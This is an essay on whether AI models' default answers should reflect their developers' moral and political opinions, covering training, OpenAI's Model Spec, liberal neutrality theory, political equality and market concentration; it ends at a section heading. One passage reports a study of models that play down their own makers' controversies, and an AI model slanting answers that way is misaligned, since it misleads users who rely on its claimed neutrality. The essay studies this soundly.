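# Should an AI Model's Default Behavior Reflect Its Developer's Moral and Political Opinions?

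## What a default is and how an opinion gets into it

An AI model's default behavior is what it does when nobody has told it how to respond. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, the chat assistant of the American company OpenAI, "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" and adds nothing else. ChatGPT could give a verdict, lay out the case on each side, or decline to discuss the matter. People at OpenAI have already made one of these responses much more likely than the others for everyone who asks. Any company that trains such a model and sets its defaults (the developer) does the same. People disagree about whether the developer's own moral and political opinions should influence those choices.

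ChatGPT has not always handled the tax question in the same way. *The politics of AI*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, records an early test in which ChatGPT answered the claim that raising taxes on people with high incomes would benefit society with one word, "Support." The testers had given ChatGPT an instruction first, so this was not quite a default, and they warned that the same inputs might not always produce the same outputs. OpenAI has since chosen a balanced answer, which it uses as an example in the Model Spec, its public account of how it wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). The answer begins with revenue for public services and rich people's greater ability to contribute, then covers weaker investment and capital flight, and leaves the verdict to the reader.

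A refusal would not have removed OpenAI's influence. In the same document, the company lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as one way a model could steer people, alongside manipulation and selective emphasis. A user who gets no answer misses arguments that might have mattered. The balanced answer also depends on someone's judgment that taxation is a contested question, meaning one on which the model should not take a side by default, and on someone's choice of which arguments to include.

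### Where an opinion can enter

To build a model, the developer's engineers first collect an enormous amount of text and use it to train a base model, which only predicts how a text continues. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* puts the text behind GPT-3.5, the model in early versions of ChatGPT, at 250 billion words. Nobody can read that much, so the engineers choose in bulk which websites and languages to include, how much weight to give encyclopedias or forums, and what a filter should discard as abusive or badly written. The opinions in the text belong to its many writers, few of whom knew they were contributing, but the developer selects which writing the model learns from. A filter against abuse might remove more of one political camp's writing than another's without anyone checking whether it does.

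A base model has no single position on taxes. It will continue a socialist pamphlet or a libertarian blog post, depending on which opening it is given. Later training on examples, ratings and written rules, called post-training, narrows this range to one assistant with a characteristic way of answering.

Staff or contractors write sample conversations for the model to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Engineers use these comparisons to train a second model to score answers, then adjust the first model to produce answers that score higher. The developer hires the raters and writes their instructions, but the raters make the individual judgments.

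Training can turn a narrow majority among raters into a strong lean (a consistent tendency to favor one side) in the model, even if no rater pursues an agenda and no manager notices the split. Suppose the model at first produces two answers to the tax question equally often, A tilting slightly toward higher taxes and B slightly against, and 55 of 100 raters prefer A. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons (the Bradley–Terry model), the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.20. In a common form of the training, the best attainable result multiplies the original odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), where β controls how tightly the training holds the model to its starting point. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4, and the model now produces A about 88 times for every 12 times it produces B. Real training rarely reaches this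 optimum, and raters judge clarity and accuracy as well as politics, so the numbers are only an illustration.

Many developers also write down how they want their models to behave in a behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The first version, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, already listed "Assume an objective point of view" as a default behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an internal process in which any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have written text, and a group from across the company's departments approves the final version. The company also collects public feedback. Outsiders can most easily see a decision at this stage, because OpenAI publishes the result.

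A written rule doesn't affect a model until someone turns it into training. When OpenAI published the first Model Spec, Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* compared its principles to those in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which written principles can guide the creation of training data. OpenAI said at the time that it would explore how far models could learn directly from the Spec.

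OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach a model behavior that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. In March 2026, two of its staff published tests that measure how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). In October the company still acknowledged a gap between the Spec and its models' behavior, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The default on paper can therefore differ from the default a user meets, and an opinion can be present in either one without the other.

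The last way an opinion can enter a default is through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message and is often hidden from the user. The developer can write one, and so can an operator, a business or person who builds a product on someone else's model. (OpenAI calls operators "developers.") Changing a system prompt is quick because it requires no retraining. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a system prompt update from January 2026 that made the default personality of one model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. That change concerned tone, but a system prompt could also carry political instructions. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise does not cover an instruction that biases answers by accident.

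### Defaults and overrides

OpenAI defines defaults as "overridable starting points," the model's best guess when neither user nor operator has stated a preference. Some are easier to override than others. The Model Spec assigns every rule and message one of five levels of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. The order below is from September 2025.

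| Level | Whose instructions belong there | Who can set aside a Model Spec rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's, in the Model Spec only | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI's, in the Model Spec or a system message | OpenAI, through a system message |
| Developer | Operators', plus some Model Spec defaults | Operators, explicitly |
| User | Users', plus Model Spec defaults such as objectivity | Users or operators, explicitly |
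| Guideline | Model Spec defaults on matters such as tone | Users or operators, explicitly or through context |

The difference between the last two rows determines how the model should answer the tax question. Avoiding profanity is a guideline, so a user can override it by asking for a realistic pirate, without mentioning swearing. Objectivity is one level higher, and overriding it takes an explicit instruction. If a user writes, "I'm a union organizer. Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", the first sentence probably suggests what the person would like to hear, but it isn't an instruction, so under OpenAI's rules the model should still give the balanced answer. If the organizer asks for the strongest case for a wealth tax, the model should write it. OpenAI's reason for requiring an explicit instruction is openness, since the person who asked for a change of stance can see that it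 happened.

OpenAI kept this arrangement when it revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the revision puts more weight on what people intend beyond the literal instruction, and a new subsection covers the use of past conversations and memories as evidence of their preferences. Greater use of such evidence could make a model drift toward each user's politics. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, however, that OpenAI kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults and does not want the model to infer a wish for a particular perspective from what it thinks people want to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

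Operators can override objectivity too. A think tank that campaigns for lower taxes could build a chatbot on an OpenAI model and instruct it to argue for tax cuts. Visitors to its site would then get the think tank's default instead of OpenAI's. OpenAI is stricter within ChatGPT itself, where its October 2025 text ruled out third-party customization that introduces biases or omissions capable of undermining users' ability to form informed opinions.

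The person in the opening example typed seven words, none of which changed the default, so they got the behavior the developer had set.

### What "reflect" can mean

PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* covers a study in which researchers had models from several parts of the world describe political figures from a list of 3,991. "Reflect" in that headline could mean any of three things, and people who argue about AI and politics often switch between them.

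The claim that a model's default reflects its developer's opinion may mean that people at the company held a view and deliberately built it in. A weaker claim is that the opinion got in unnoticed. Staff who favor higher taxes might find one draft answer more reasonable than another, or write rating instructions that reward arguments they already find persuasive, while sincerely believing that they were only improving quality. The weakest claim is only that the model's default matches the company's opinion. The company favors higher taxes and the model's answers lean that way, but they would have done so whatever the company thought, perhaps because the text it was trained on leaned that way.

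Whether a model's answers match its developer's opinions by coincidence depends on what would happen if everyone at the company had the opposite politics but the same raw material to work with. If the answers would stay the same, the match is a coincidence. If they would change, the company's opinions influenced them, though perhaps not intentionally. Outsiders cannot run this experiment, so a measured lean alone proves little about motive. David Rozado, a researcher who found that models from several companies leaned slightly left, likewise cautioned against reading his results as evidence that companies deliberately train political preferences into their models, in remarks quoted by The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site.

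The three claims call for different remedies. A developer that deliberately put an opinion into the model can stop doing so. A developer that let one in unknowingly has to measure the lean before correcting it. If the model's lean matches the developer's opinion only by coincidence, the developer has no opinion of its own to remove, but users still get the lean. A developer that measures a lean and releases the model anyway has decided to leave it in place, even if the lean was unintended. That decision may be defensible if the available corrections would do more damage.

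### Whose opinions count as the developer's

"The developer's opinions" is an imprecise phrase because people within a company disagree. Its owners' views, even outspoken ones, do not necessarily show up in the product. Elon Musk's company xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output, yet in research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, both Democratic and Republican respondents perceived its models as having the second strongest left-leaning slant of those tested, after OpenAI's. These perceptions do not show where the slant came from, but they suggest that an owner's stated aims do not determine how people perceive a model's answers.

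Staff views have more chances than an owner's to enter a model's defaults, because engineers choose the training text and employees write the specification. If nearly all of them share a view, they may not recognize it as one. OpenAI reports being pleasantly surprised that people can often reach real consensus on its Model Spec once they write the trade-offs down precisely. That is a point in the procedure's favor, but agreement among colleagues at one company is weak evidence that the public agrees.

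Many raters are contractors with no say in company policy. Their instructions cannot cover every case, so they use their own judgment when the instructions don't apply.

The company as a body has opinions only in the sense that it adopts positions through some procedure, such as issuing a public statement, making a policy submission or approving a specification. Strictly speaking, these are the developer's opinions, and the private views of owners, staff and raters are not. The developer is still answerable for how those private views affect the model, since it decided who would do the work and whether to keep the results. OpenAI separates its corporate position from what its models produce. Under the 2025 text, when a user presses a model to pick a side, the model should remind the user that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's point of view.

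### Three responses

A developer can respond to this in three ways. It can design and test the default so that its opinions do not affect the answers. It can disclose which views the default favors, however those views got there. Or it can let the model express certain opinions by default and publicly defend them as the company's own.

A developer can make a model neutral by default on some moral questions and have it take a position on others. In its published 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to give context on whether euthanasia should be legal without taking a stance, and to state clearly that slavery is wrong.

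## Liberal neutrality and whether it binds a company

OpenAI's rule for euthanasia, which is to explain the question and take no stance, resembles a rule that many political philosophers want governments to follow. Liberal neutrality is the view that a state should not take sides between its citizens' ideas of how to live. It extends the older idea of religious toleration, that a government which taxes Catholics, Muslims and atheists alike should not declare one of them right. Some theorists apply the same thought to every dispute about what makes a life worthwhile. Richard Arneson describes this extension in *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy* (2003), though he thinks liberal neutrality has failed.

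People who want neutral AI models often appeal to this view. Whether it supports their position depends on why a state should be neutral and whether those reasons also apply to a company.

### What the theory asks of a state

The best-known version of liberal neutrality comes from the American philosopher John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls used the term "comprehensive doctrine" for a person's overall view of what is right and valuable in life, such as Catholicism or the utilitarian belief that only happiness matters in itself. He thought that careful and honest people in a free society would never all agree about such doctrines, however long they argued.

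*Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* formalizes his argument from this disagreement to neutrality. Political power is legitimate only if it rests on principles that all reasonable citizens can accept. A legitimate constitution therefore cannot rely on any comprehensive doctrine, because some reasonable citizen will hold another that conflicts with it. It can still rely on narrower political ideas, such as the freedom and equality of citizens, provided that no reasonable doctrine conflicts with them.

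Rawls gives a veto only to citizens he calls "reasonable," who already accept that other people are free and equal, so a defender of slavery does not get one. A liberal can therefore consistently accept that OpenAI stays silent on euthanasia but takes a firm stand against slavery.

Philosophers disagree about what a neutral state has to do. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Will Kymlicka distinguished neutral consequences, which require a state to help or hinder every way of life equally, from neutral justification, which only forbids it to defend a policy by saying that one way of life is better than another. Kymlicka thought Rawls meant neutral justification, because civil liberties alone guarantee unequal consequences. When people are free to choose how to live, some ways of life attract followers and others die out.

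Alan Patten argues in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) that neutrality of intention and neutrality of effect are both inadequate standards. Suppose legislators make the majority religion official. They have no opinion on whether it is true, but they expect citizens to obey the state more readily if it shares their faith. Their intentions are neutral between religions, yet almost anyone would say the policy is not. Judged by its effects, the policy is not neutral, but neither is nearly every other policy, including freedom of speech, which puts dull and unpopular creeds at a disadvantage.

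Patten proposed judging a policy by whether it gives rival ways of life equivalent help, which he called neutrality of treatment. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket neutrally, even if too few residents like cricket to play a game. A state is not neutral in this sense if it taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in its rival at 25%, even if nobody meant to disfavor either and the tax changes nobody's habits.

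### One answer about euthanasia

The three standards (intent, effect and treatment) can give different verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a user asks an AI model whether euthanasia should be legal. The model writes two paragraphs about control over one's own death and the relief of suffering, and two about the sanctity of life and the pressure that legalization might put on disabled or elderly people. The developer asked for the best arguments on both sides and did not intend to change anyone's mind. A thousand people read the answer. Beforehand, 500 favor legalization and 500 oppose it. Afterwards, 540 favor it.

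This answer is neutral in intent and, as far as a reader can tell, in treatment, but not in effect. To make it neutral in effect, the developer would have to weaken the case for legalization, or strengthen the case against, until opinion ended up where it started. A model built this way could never change the balance of opinion on any contested question, however good the arguments were. I think that is a bad aim for a source of information, and Patten rejects neutrality of effect in states for a similar reason.

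Now suppose the developer removes religious arguments only because they draw complaints, and nobody at the company thinks less of religion. The developer's intent is neutral, as in Patten's example of an official church, but its treatment is not, because the model now omits what many opponents of euthanasia regard as their main argument. The measured effect could easily be zero if religious readers already knew the argument and other readers would have ignored it.

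Intent can also be non-neutral when the text is balanced. An executive who favors legalization might learn that balanced answers tend to increase support for it, and order scrupulous balance for that reason. The text would be the same as in the first case. Patten would say that the executive violates neutrality of aim, which forbids trying to make one view more successful. The executive also violates what Patten separately calls neutrality of justification, which forbids acting on a judgment that one view is better.

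Neutrality of treatment is difficult too, because somebody has to decide what counts as equal help. The philanthropist in Patten's example can give two projects the same amount of money, but arguments have no comparable unit. If one side has five good arguments and the other has two, giving them equal space means padding one side or cutting the other. Equal standards may be a better measure than equal space. They would mean the same demand for evidence, the same willingness to write a persuasive essay, and the same number of unrequested caveats for each side.

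The standards are also less separate than they look. *Perfectionism for Neutralists* (Lowry, 2011) reports the philosopher Michael Pendlebury's argument that a policy's bad effects on a group can reasonably weaken its justification in that group's eyes. A developer that learned of the shift from 500 to 540 would owe opponents of euthanasia an explanation of why it left the answer alone, even if it had a good reason. Tahzib (2019) goes further and treats neutrality as having consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions.

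### Why be neutral, and why not

Defenders of neutrality usually derive it from a more basic value. Some appeal to respect for persons, arguing that because people can think and act on reasons, anyone who wants to govern them should offer principles they could accept by their own standards. Others appeal to autonomy. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that a state which adjusts people's options to improve their choices manipulates and insults them, even when it forces nobody. Rawls appealed to legitimacy. Patten prefers fairness. If a town builds an expensive lacrosse stadium out of general taxes and does nothing comparable for other pastimes, it makes people who dislike lacrosse pay for what others enjoy and leaves them less to spend on their own pastimes. He treats fairness as a weighty reason for neutrality, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

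Perfectionists reject neutrality because they hold that some ways of living are better than others and that the state may sometimes promote them. Joseph Raz, the most influential perfectionist, was a liberal who put great weight on autonomy, but he thought it valuable only when people use it to choose among worthwhile options. In his view, a government could therefore discourage worthless options without taking away anything of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he also warned that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of a culture because they need political support to survive.

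The perfectionist answer about respect matters most for AI. Perfectionists argue that respecting a person is different from respecting all of their opinions, since people can revise their opinions. On this view, a state that favors a sound ideal and gives its reasons is engaging its citizens' ability to reason. Martha Nussbaum, who defends neutrality, replies that some beliefs are so central to people's search for meaning that when the state denigrates them, it marks the believers as lesser citizens.

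If the perfectionists are right about this, a model that argues openly for legal euthanasia may respect its users well enough, because they can see the argument and reject it, but a model that leaves out the best objection does not. So the argument from respect is stronger against a hidden bias than against a stated opinion, which isn't what most people who appeal to neutrality have in mind.

Perfectionists also have an answer on autonomy. George Sher argued that no government can avoid shaping its citizens' preferences, so doing it on purpose doesn't reduce their autonomy further. Ronald Dworkin accepted that everyone lives under the influence of other people's ideas, but he insisted that this environment should grow out of the separate choices of millions of people and that no majority should impose it. A developer's default is hard to reconcile with Dworkin's view, because a few people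 write it and everyone who asks receives it.

Patten raises the more practical worry that states are likely to misjudge which lives are worthwhile. This applies just as strongly to companies, because a few hundred colleagues in one city may be very good at building models and still have a narrow idea of how to live.

### From the state to a company

Even someone convinced that states should be neutral needs a further argument before the conclusion reaches OpenAI or xAI. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote Rawls on the neutral state and then say in a single sentence that the abstract principles also apply to private actors such as AI developers. They go on to list reasons for and against neutral models, but they do not defend that step. Written out, the argument would look something like this:

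1. The state must be neutral between ideas of the good life because it has some feature F, and anything else with F must be neutral too.
2. A large AI developer has F.
3. So a large AI developer must be neutral between ideas of the good life.

Patten gives a reason for caution about the first premise. He says governments have a general fairness-based reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. A company is neither, so whether neutrality binds it depends on what F is.

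The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued from the premise that coercing people without justification is wrong. As *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* reconstructs his argument, political power is always coercive, so the state owes everyone a justification for using it. Even an opera subsidy, which forces nobody to attend, usually spends money that the state collected by force. On this account, neutrality doesn't bind a developer, because nobody is punished for ignoring ChatGPT and subscribers can cancel. But some neutralists also object to a government campaign in praise of marriage because of its message. Coercion can't be their only reason for requiring neutrality, and a private company can send messages too.

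**Inescapability.** Most people cannot leave their state without giving up their home, job and friends, whereas most users can change chatbots in a few minutes. The exceptions are users whose employer or school has chosen an assistant for them. How easily everyone else can leave depends on the developer's market power and on how much rival models differ. For now, chatbots are somewhat hard to escape, but much less so than a state.

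**Speaking for everyone.** A state acts in the name of all its citizens, including the ones it disparages. Patten therefore sees a special harm, beyond the practical disadvantage, in laws that let only opposite-sex couples marry, because through them the state tells gay and lesbian citizens that they are not full members. No company speaks for its customers in this sense. However, *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of models that play down their own makers' controversies, points out that many AI companies tell the public that their models are neutral or that they are trying to make them so. This gives users a reason to rely on the company, which misleads them if it then slips its own views into the model. But this is a duty of honesty, which a company could escape by dropping the claim, and it doesn't constrain a developer that announces its politics from the start.

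States shape the conditions of public life, from schools to property law. Of the features that might bind a state to neutrality, this is the one a large developer most plausibly shares, because people increasingly base decisions on explanations, summaries and advice from AI models. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) uses the term "systemically impactful" for AI that affects people's wellbeing on a large scale and can build bias into institutions. Its examples include systems that sentence suspects, allocate medical resources and distribute social benefits. When a public agency uses a model for such work, neutrality applies without any extension of the theory, because the agency is part of the state and is responsible for the tools it uses.

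The trouble with this feature is that many other institutions have it too. Churches and newspapers have shaped public life for centuries, and liberals have wanted them free to take sides. The table roughly compares some familiar institutions on all four features, though the entries vary by country.

| Institution | Coerces people | Hard to avoid | Speaks for everyone | Shapes public life | Neutrality that people usually expect |
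|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Between religions at least |
| Newspaper | No | No | No | Yes | In news reports, not in editorials |
| Church | No | Rarely | No, only for members | Yes | None |
| Electric utility | No | Yes | No | A little | Equal service to every customer |
| Public broadcaster | Indirectly, where the public must pay for it | Paying often is | Often | Yes | Impartial coverage |
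| Large AI developer | No | Sometimes | No, though some claim neutrality | Increasingly | Disputed |

A church may preach against euthanasia to anyone who comes in. A power company may not cut off a hospice because the company's directors object to euthanasia there, but the directors may sign a public letter against it. A public broadcaster may neither refuse service over such an objection nor publicly oppose euthanasia, for much the same reasons as a state, since everyone pays for it and it is supposed to serve everyone.

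The developer serves everyone, as the utility does, but it produces words, as the newspaper does. The utility can be neutral by delivering the same product to everyone, because electricity carries no opinion. A model that treats every customer identically may still tell all of them that euthanasia should be legal. Equal service would still rule out giving a Catholic student worse help with an essay than an atheist. A developer that did so would be acting like the utility that cuts off the hospice, and people can object to that without relying on a theory of the state.

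So I think the analogy with the state proves less than its proponents hope. A developer doesn't coerce people, they can avoid it to some extent, and any role it has in speaking for everyone is one it chose. The only serious reason for premise 2 is that a developer helps shape the background of public life, and this supports a special duty only if its influence is much larger than a newspaper's or works differently.

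### Taxes and immigration are a different kind of question

Many applications of liberal neutrality to AI miss a second gap, which is that the doctrine concerns ideas of the good life, while disputes about taxes and immigration are mostly about justice. Ideas of the good life include whether to worship, whether ambition is worth the sacrifices, and what makes a death a good one. Justice concerns what people owe one another and what the law may require, and liberal states routinely take sides on it. A government that sets the top rate of income tax at 45% rejects the views of everyone who thinks the just rate is 20% or 70%, and no liberal neutralist thinks it is wrong to do so.

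If a developer had exactly the duties of a liberal state, it would therefore be free to have a view on the wealth tax, but it would have to be careful on topics where people don't look for political bias. Suppose a user asks whether to turn down a promotion to spend more time at her temple. A model that treats the career as the sensible choice and the temple as a hobby is favoring one idea of the good life over another, and a test about party politics would not detect this.

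Euthanasia raises both a question about the good, whether a life of great suffering still has value, and a question of justice, whether the law should punish a doctor who ends it. Rawls accepted that the state could legislate on such matters. On abortion, he asked citizens to argue from political values, such as respect for human life and the equality of women, rather than from their comprehensive doctrines. A model that copied this standard literally would give a verdict on euthanasia and omit the religious arguments. Under OpenAI's rule, a model should do roughly the opposite, giving the context but no verdict.

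Critics dispute the distinction between justice and the good. Quong (2005) stated the asymmetry objection in *Disagreement, asymmetry, and liberal legitimacy*. Political liberals conclude that the state must not act on any view of the good life, because reasonable people disagree about it. But they let the state act on views of justice, about which reasonable people also disagree. The objection is that the theory treats similar cases differently.

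Fowler and Stemplowska (2014) review replies to the asymmetry objection in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*. A liberal could deny that reasonable people disagree about justice, but abortion makes that hard to believe. Or a liberal could follow Gaus and say that the state may not act on views about justice either, unless every reasonable person has grounds to prefer the resulting policy to all alternatives. Quong answers that almost no policy would pass this test. People might agree that everyone should have a fair share but disagree about how large it should be.

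Quong replies by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. In a foundational disagreement, the parties share no premises that could settle the matter. For example, Mike thinks recreational drugs are wrong because God forbids them, while Sara is an atheist who thinks nothing is wrong unless it affects other people. In a justificatory disagreement, the parties share a standard but apply it differently. Tony thinks religious freedom means the state may not force the Catholic Church to ordain women, and Sara thinks equality of opportunity outweighs that, but each can see that the other is appealing to a real political value. Quong holds that reasonable disputes about justice are always justificatory, because he defines reasonable people as those who already want fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. Someone who loses a fair vote can then accept the result, because the winning argument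 rests on values she shares.

Fowler and Stemplowska think this creates a dilemma about how much the parties must share. If they must accept every value the other side invokes, many ordinary disputes about justice turn out to be foundational, and the state may not act on them. If sharing a few basic values such as freedom and equality is enough, Mike and Sara might share those and could agree to settle their religious difference by a vote as well. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* goes further and argues that people can reasonably reject the commitment to reciprocity on which the theory rests.

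If the objection succeeds, the consequences for the developer depend on how liberals respond. One response is to let the state promote the good as well, which leaves no duty of neutrality to extend to companies. Gaus instead demands much wider agreement before the state acts on anything. That standard seems nearly impossible for a government to meet, since it has to set some tax rate, even if that rate is zero. A chatbot doesn't need a tax policy, so its developer can meet the standard fairly easily, at least where doing so means giving no verdict.

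Quong's view doesn't help a developer that wants to take sides either. He argues that the losers should accept a policy because it came out of a fair procedure, such as an election, but voters did not choose the people who write a model's defaults.

### Political equality as another ground

Political equality gives developers a reason for restraint that does not depend on neutrality about the good. Citizens of a democracy should have something like equal chances to influence the laws they all live under. A company that tilts its model's answers on immigration gives its own staff a means of influence that other citizens lack. Unlike an elected government that sets a 45% tax rate, the company has no mandate from voters. This objection covers the questions of justice that liberal neutrality leaves out, and it doesn't depend on claiming that developers coerce anyone or resemble a government.

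It also helps with unintended leans. If nobody chose the lean and nobody knows about it, users may be getting poor information, but no member of staff is exercising extra political power. Someone is exercising that power once the company has measured the lean and kept it because colleagues like the result.

I think political equality is the better ground for political questions, though it has limits. Newspaper owners also have more influence than their readers, and most democracies tolerate that. Anyone who wants developers to be more restrained than newspapers has to show, with evidence about markets and persuasion, that developers' influence is greater or harder to notice and answer. The older concern for autonomy also fits the woman with the promotion and the temple better than political equality does, since her decision makes no law.

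### Fair principles in place of the developer's own

If a developer accepts that its own opinions should not decide its model's values, it needs another way to choose them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued for finding a fair way to choose principles among people who will go on disagreeing. He rejected the alternative of finding the true moral theory and building it in. Even if a company had found that theory, it could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so it would be imposing its values on people who reject them. With a powerful technology, he warned, that could become a form of domination. For his fair way of choosing, he drew on theories that, as he acknowledged, philosophers had devised for the state.

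Gabriel's first proposal is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, and human rights are the leading candidate. He acknowledges that rights against violence have wide support but settle few cases, while rights to health care or education would guide a model further but have less support. He also looked at published codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 documents found convergence on principles such as transparency and fairness, but the largest share of the documents came from companies and private industry, Africa and South America had little part in them, and the signatories might not have meant the same thing by "fairness."

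Another proposal borrows Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel guessed that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and perhaps to benefit the worst-off most. He later helped test part of this guess in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position chose principles favoring the worst-off more often than people who knew theirs. The difference came from thinking more about fairness, not from their politics or their attitude to risk.

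This is decent evidence that the procedure changes what people choose, but it doesn't produce a neutral default, because priority for the worst-off is a contested view about justice. A model that applied it to the wealth tax would lean toward supporting the tax. The principle might still be fair in the sense that nobody picked it to suit themselves, but that would do little to reassure a libertarian user.

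Gabriel's remaining proposal is to combine people's views, either by adding up their preferences or through voting and public discussion. Impossibility theorems that followed from the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow show that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one must violate some very mild conditions. Preferences are also often inconsistent or badly informed. Gabriel gave up on using idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if they were rational and well informed, because such people can still want to harm others. *The alignment problem's problem* (Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) objects that he gave up too quickly. Using idealized preferences to set a default on a contested question such as immigration would also require somebody at the company to say what well-informed people think about it.

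In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling (2025) criticize two common answers to what an AI system should aim at: following human intentions, and being "helpful, honest and harmless." They call both incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to a system that works in many settings and affects many parties. On the tax question, for example, a verdict and a balanced summary could both be helpful, honest and harmless. They also think the justification for these answers is of the wrong kind, because it leaves out what the developer owes to people who live with the results and hold different values. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process instead.

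Such a process is hard to find. Schuster and Kilov examined three existing methods, crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and Constitutional AI. According to a summary by MINT, their research group, they found that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of the three gives good grounds for believing that a model's controversial answers are correct, or the political legitimacy to impose them anyway. A company that organizes a fairer process still decides whom to invite, what to ask them, and whether to adopt the result. To meet Gabriel and Keeling's standard, OpenAI would probably have to let outsiders overrule the employees who approve its Model Spec, at least on some questions.

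## The argument from concentrated influence

The argument from concentrated influence is an attempt to show that a large developer should be more restrained with its opinions than a newspaper. It runs as follows:

1. A few developers supply the AI models that a very large number of people use.
2. A default repeats the same lean in every conversation where it applies.
3. Such leans move people's opinions.
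4. The people whose opinions move cannot vote the developer out.
5. Nobody should use great influence over public opinion to advance their own views if the people affected cannot hold them to account.
6. So a developer should not use its default to advance its own moral and political views.

People who make this argument often leave out premise 5, which many newspaper owners would reject. The conclusion doesn't cover a lean that nobody at the company knows about.

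For the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) chose universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, partly because AI companies have a stake in it. OpenResearch, a nonprofit whose chair is OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has studied basic income as a response to job losses from AI. Suppose OpenAI's staff favored the policy and gave ChatGPT a sympathetic default answer about it. The answer might be no more one-sided than a newspaper column, but everyone who asked about the policy would get it, with no author's name attached.

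### A few sources or a thousand

ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users in June 2026, although its market share had just fallen below half for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). The market research company Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4%, Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3%, with every other assistant below 5%, according to a Russian news report, Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026).

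The market looks more lopsided when analysts count sessions instead of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives an estimate for six chatbots in September 2026. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month is a monthly user of both, which probably explains much of the gap between the two measures. In December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) still ranked ChatGPT first, with Gemini and Claude gaining quickly and the growth of xAI's Grok largely stalled. None of these counts includes all the products that operators build on the same few models.

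The number of sources matters because their political leans can cancel out. Suppose people get their political information equally from n sources. A source's lean is positive if it favors the right and negative if it favors the left. The leans have an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of s, so s is roughly how far a typical source is from the middle. The correlation between any two leans is r.

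The average lean is the sum of all the leans divided by n. The variance of that sum consists of n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The table shows its square root, which is the typical size of the lean left over after cancellation.

| Equally used sources | Independent leans (r = 0) | Correlated leans (r = 0.5) |
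|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03s | 0.71s |
| 3 | 0.58s | 0.82s |

If s, the typical size of one source's lean, were worth two percentage points of public opinion, 1,000 independent sources would typically shift the average by 0.06 points and three would shift it by about 1.2. The mathematical case for worrying about concentration is that, when leans are independent, going from a thousand sources to three makes the typical leftover lean about 18 times larger.

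Correlation between sources weakens that case considerably. At r = 0.5, going from a thousand sources to three increases the leftover lean by only about 15%, because most of it remains even with a thousand. Developers' leans may well be correlated, since they train on overlapping text and hire similar people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 41 models on a scale of American voters, and all of them fell on the Democratic side. If a shared lean is the problem, breaking up the largest companies would do little about it, and adding new models would help only if they leaned in different directions.

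In practice, sources also have audiences of different sizes. If their leans are independent, the variance of the audience-weighted average lean is s² times the sum of the squared market shares. With Sensor Tower's shares, the leftover lean is about 0.55s, nearly the same as with three equal companies. With Graphite's estimate, it is at least 0.81s, which is closer to the result for one company than for three equal ones.

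This illustration treats every source as equally persuasive and politics as a single line from left to right. It also overstates how independent newspapers were of one another in the past, since many shared owners and printed the same agency reports.

### Whether a lean moves opinions

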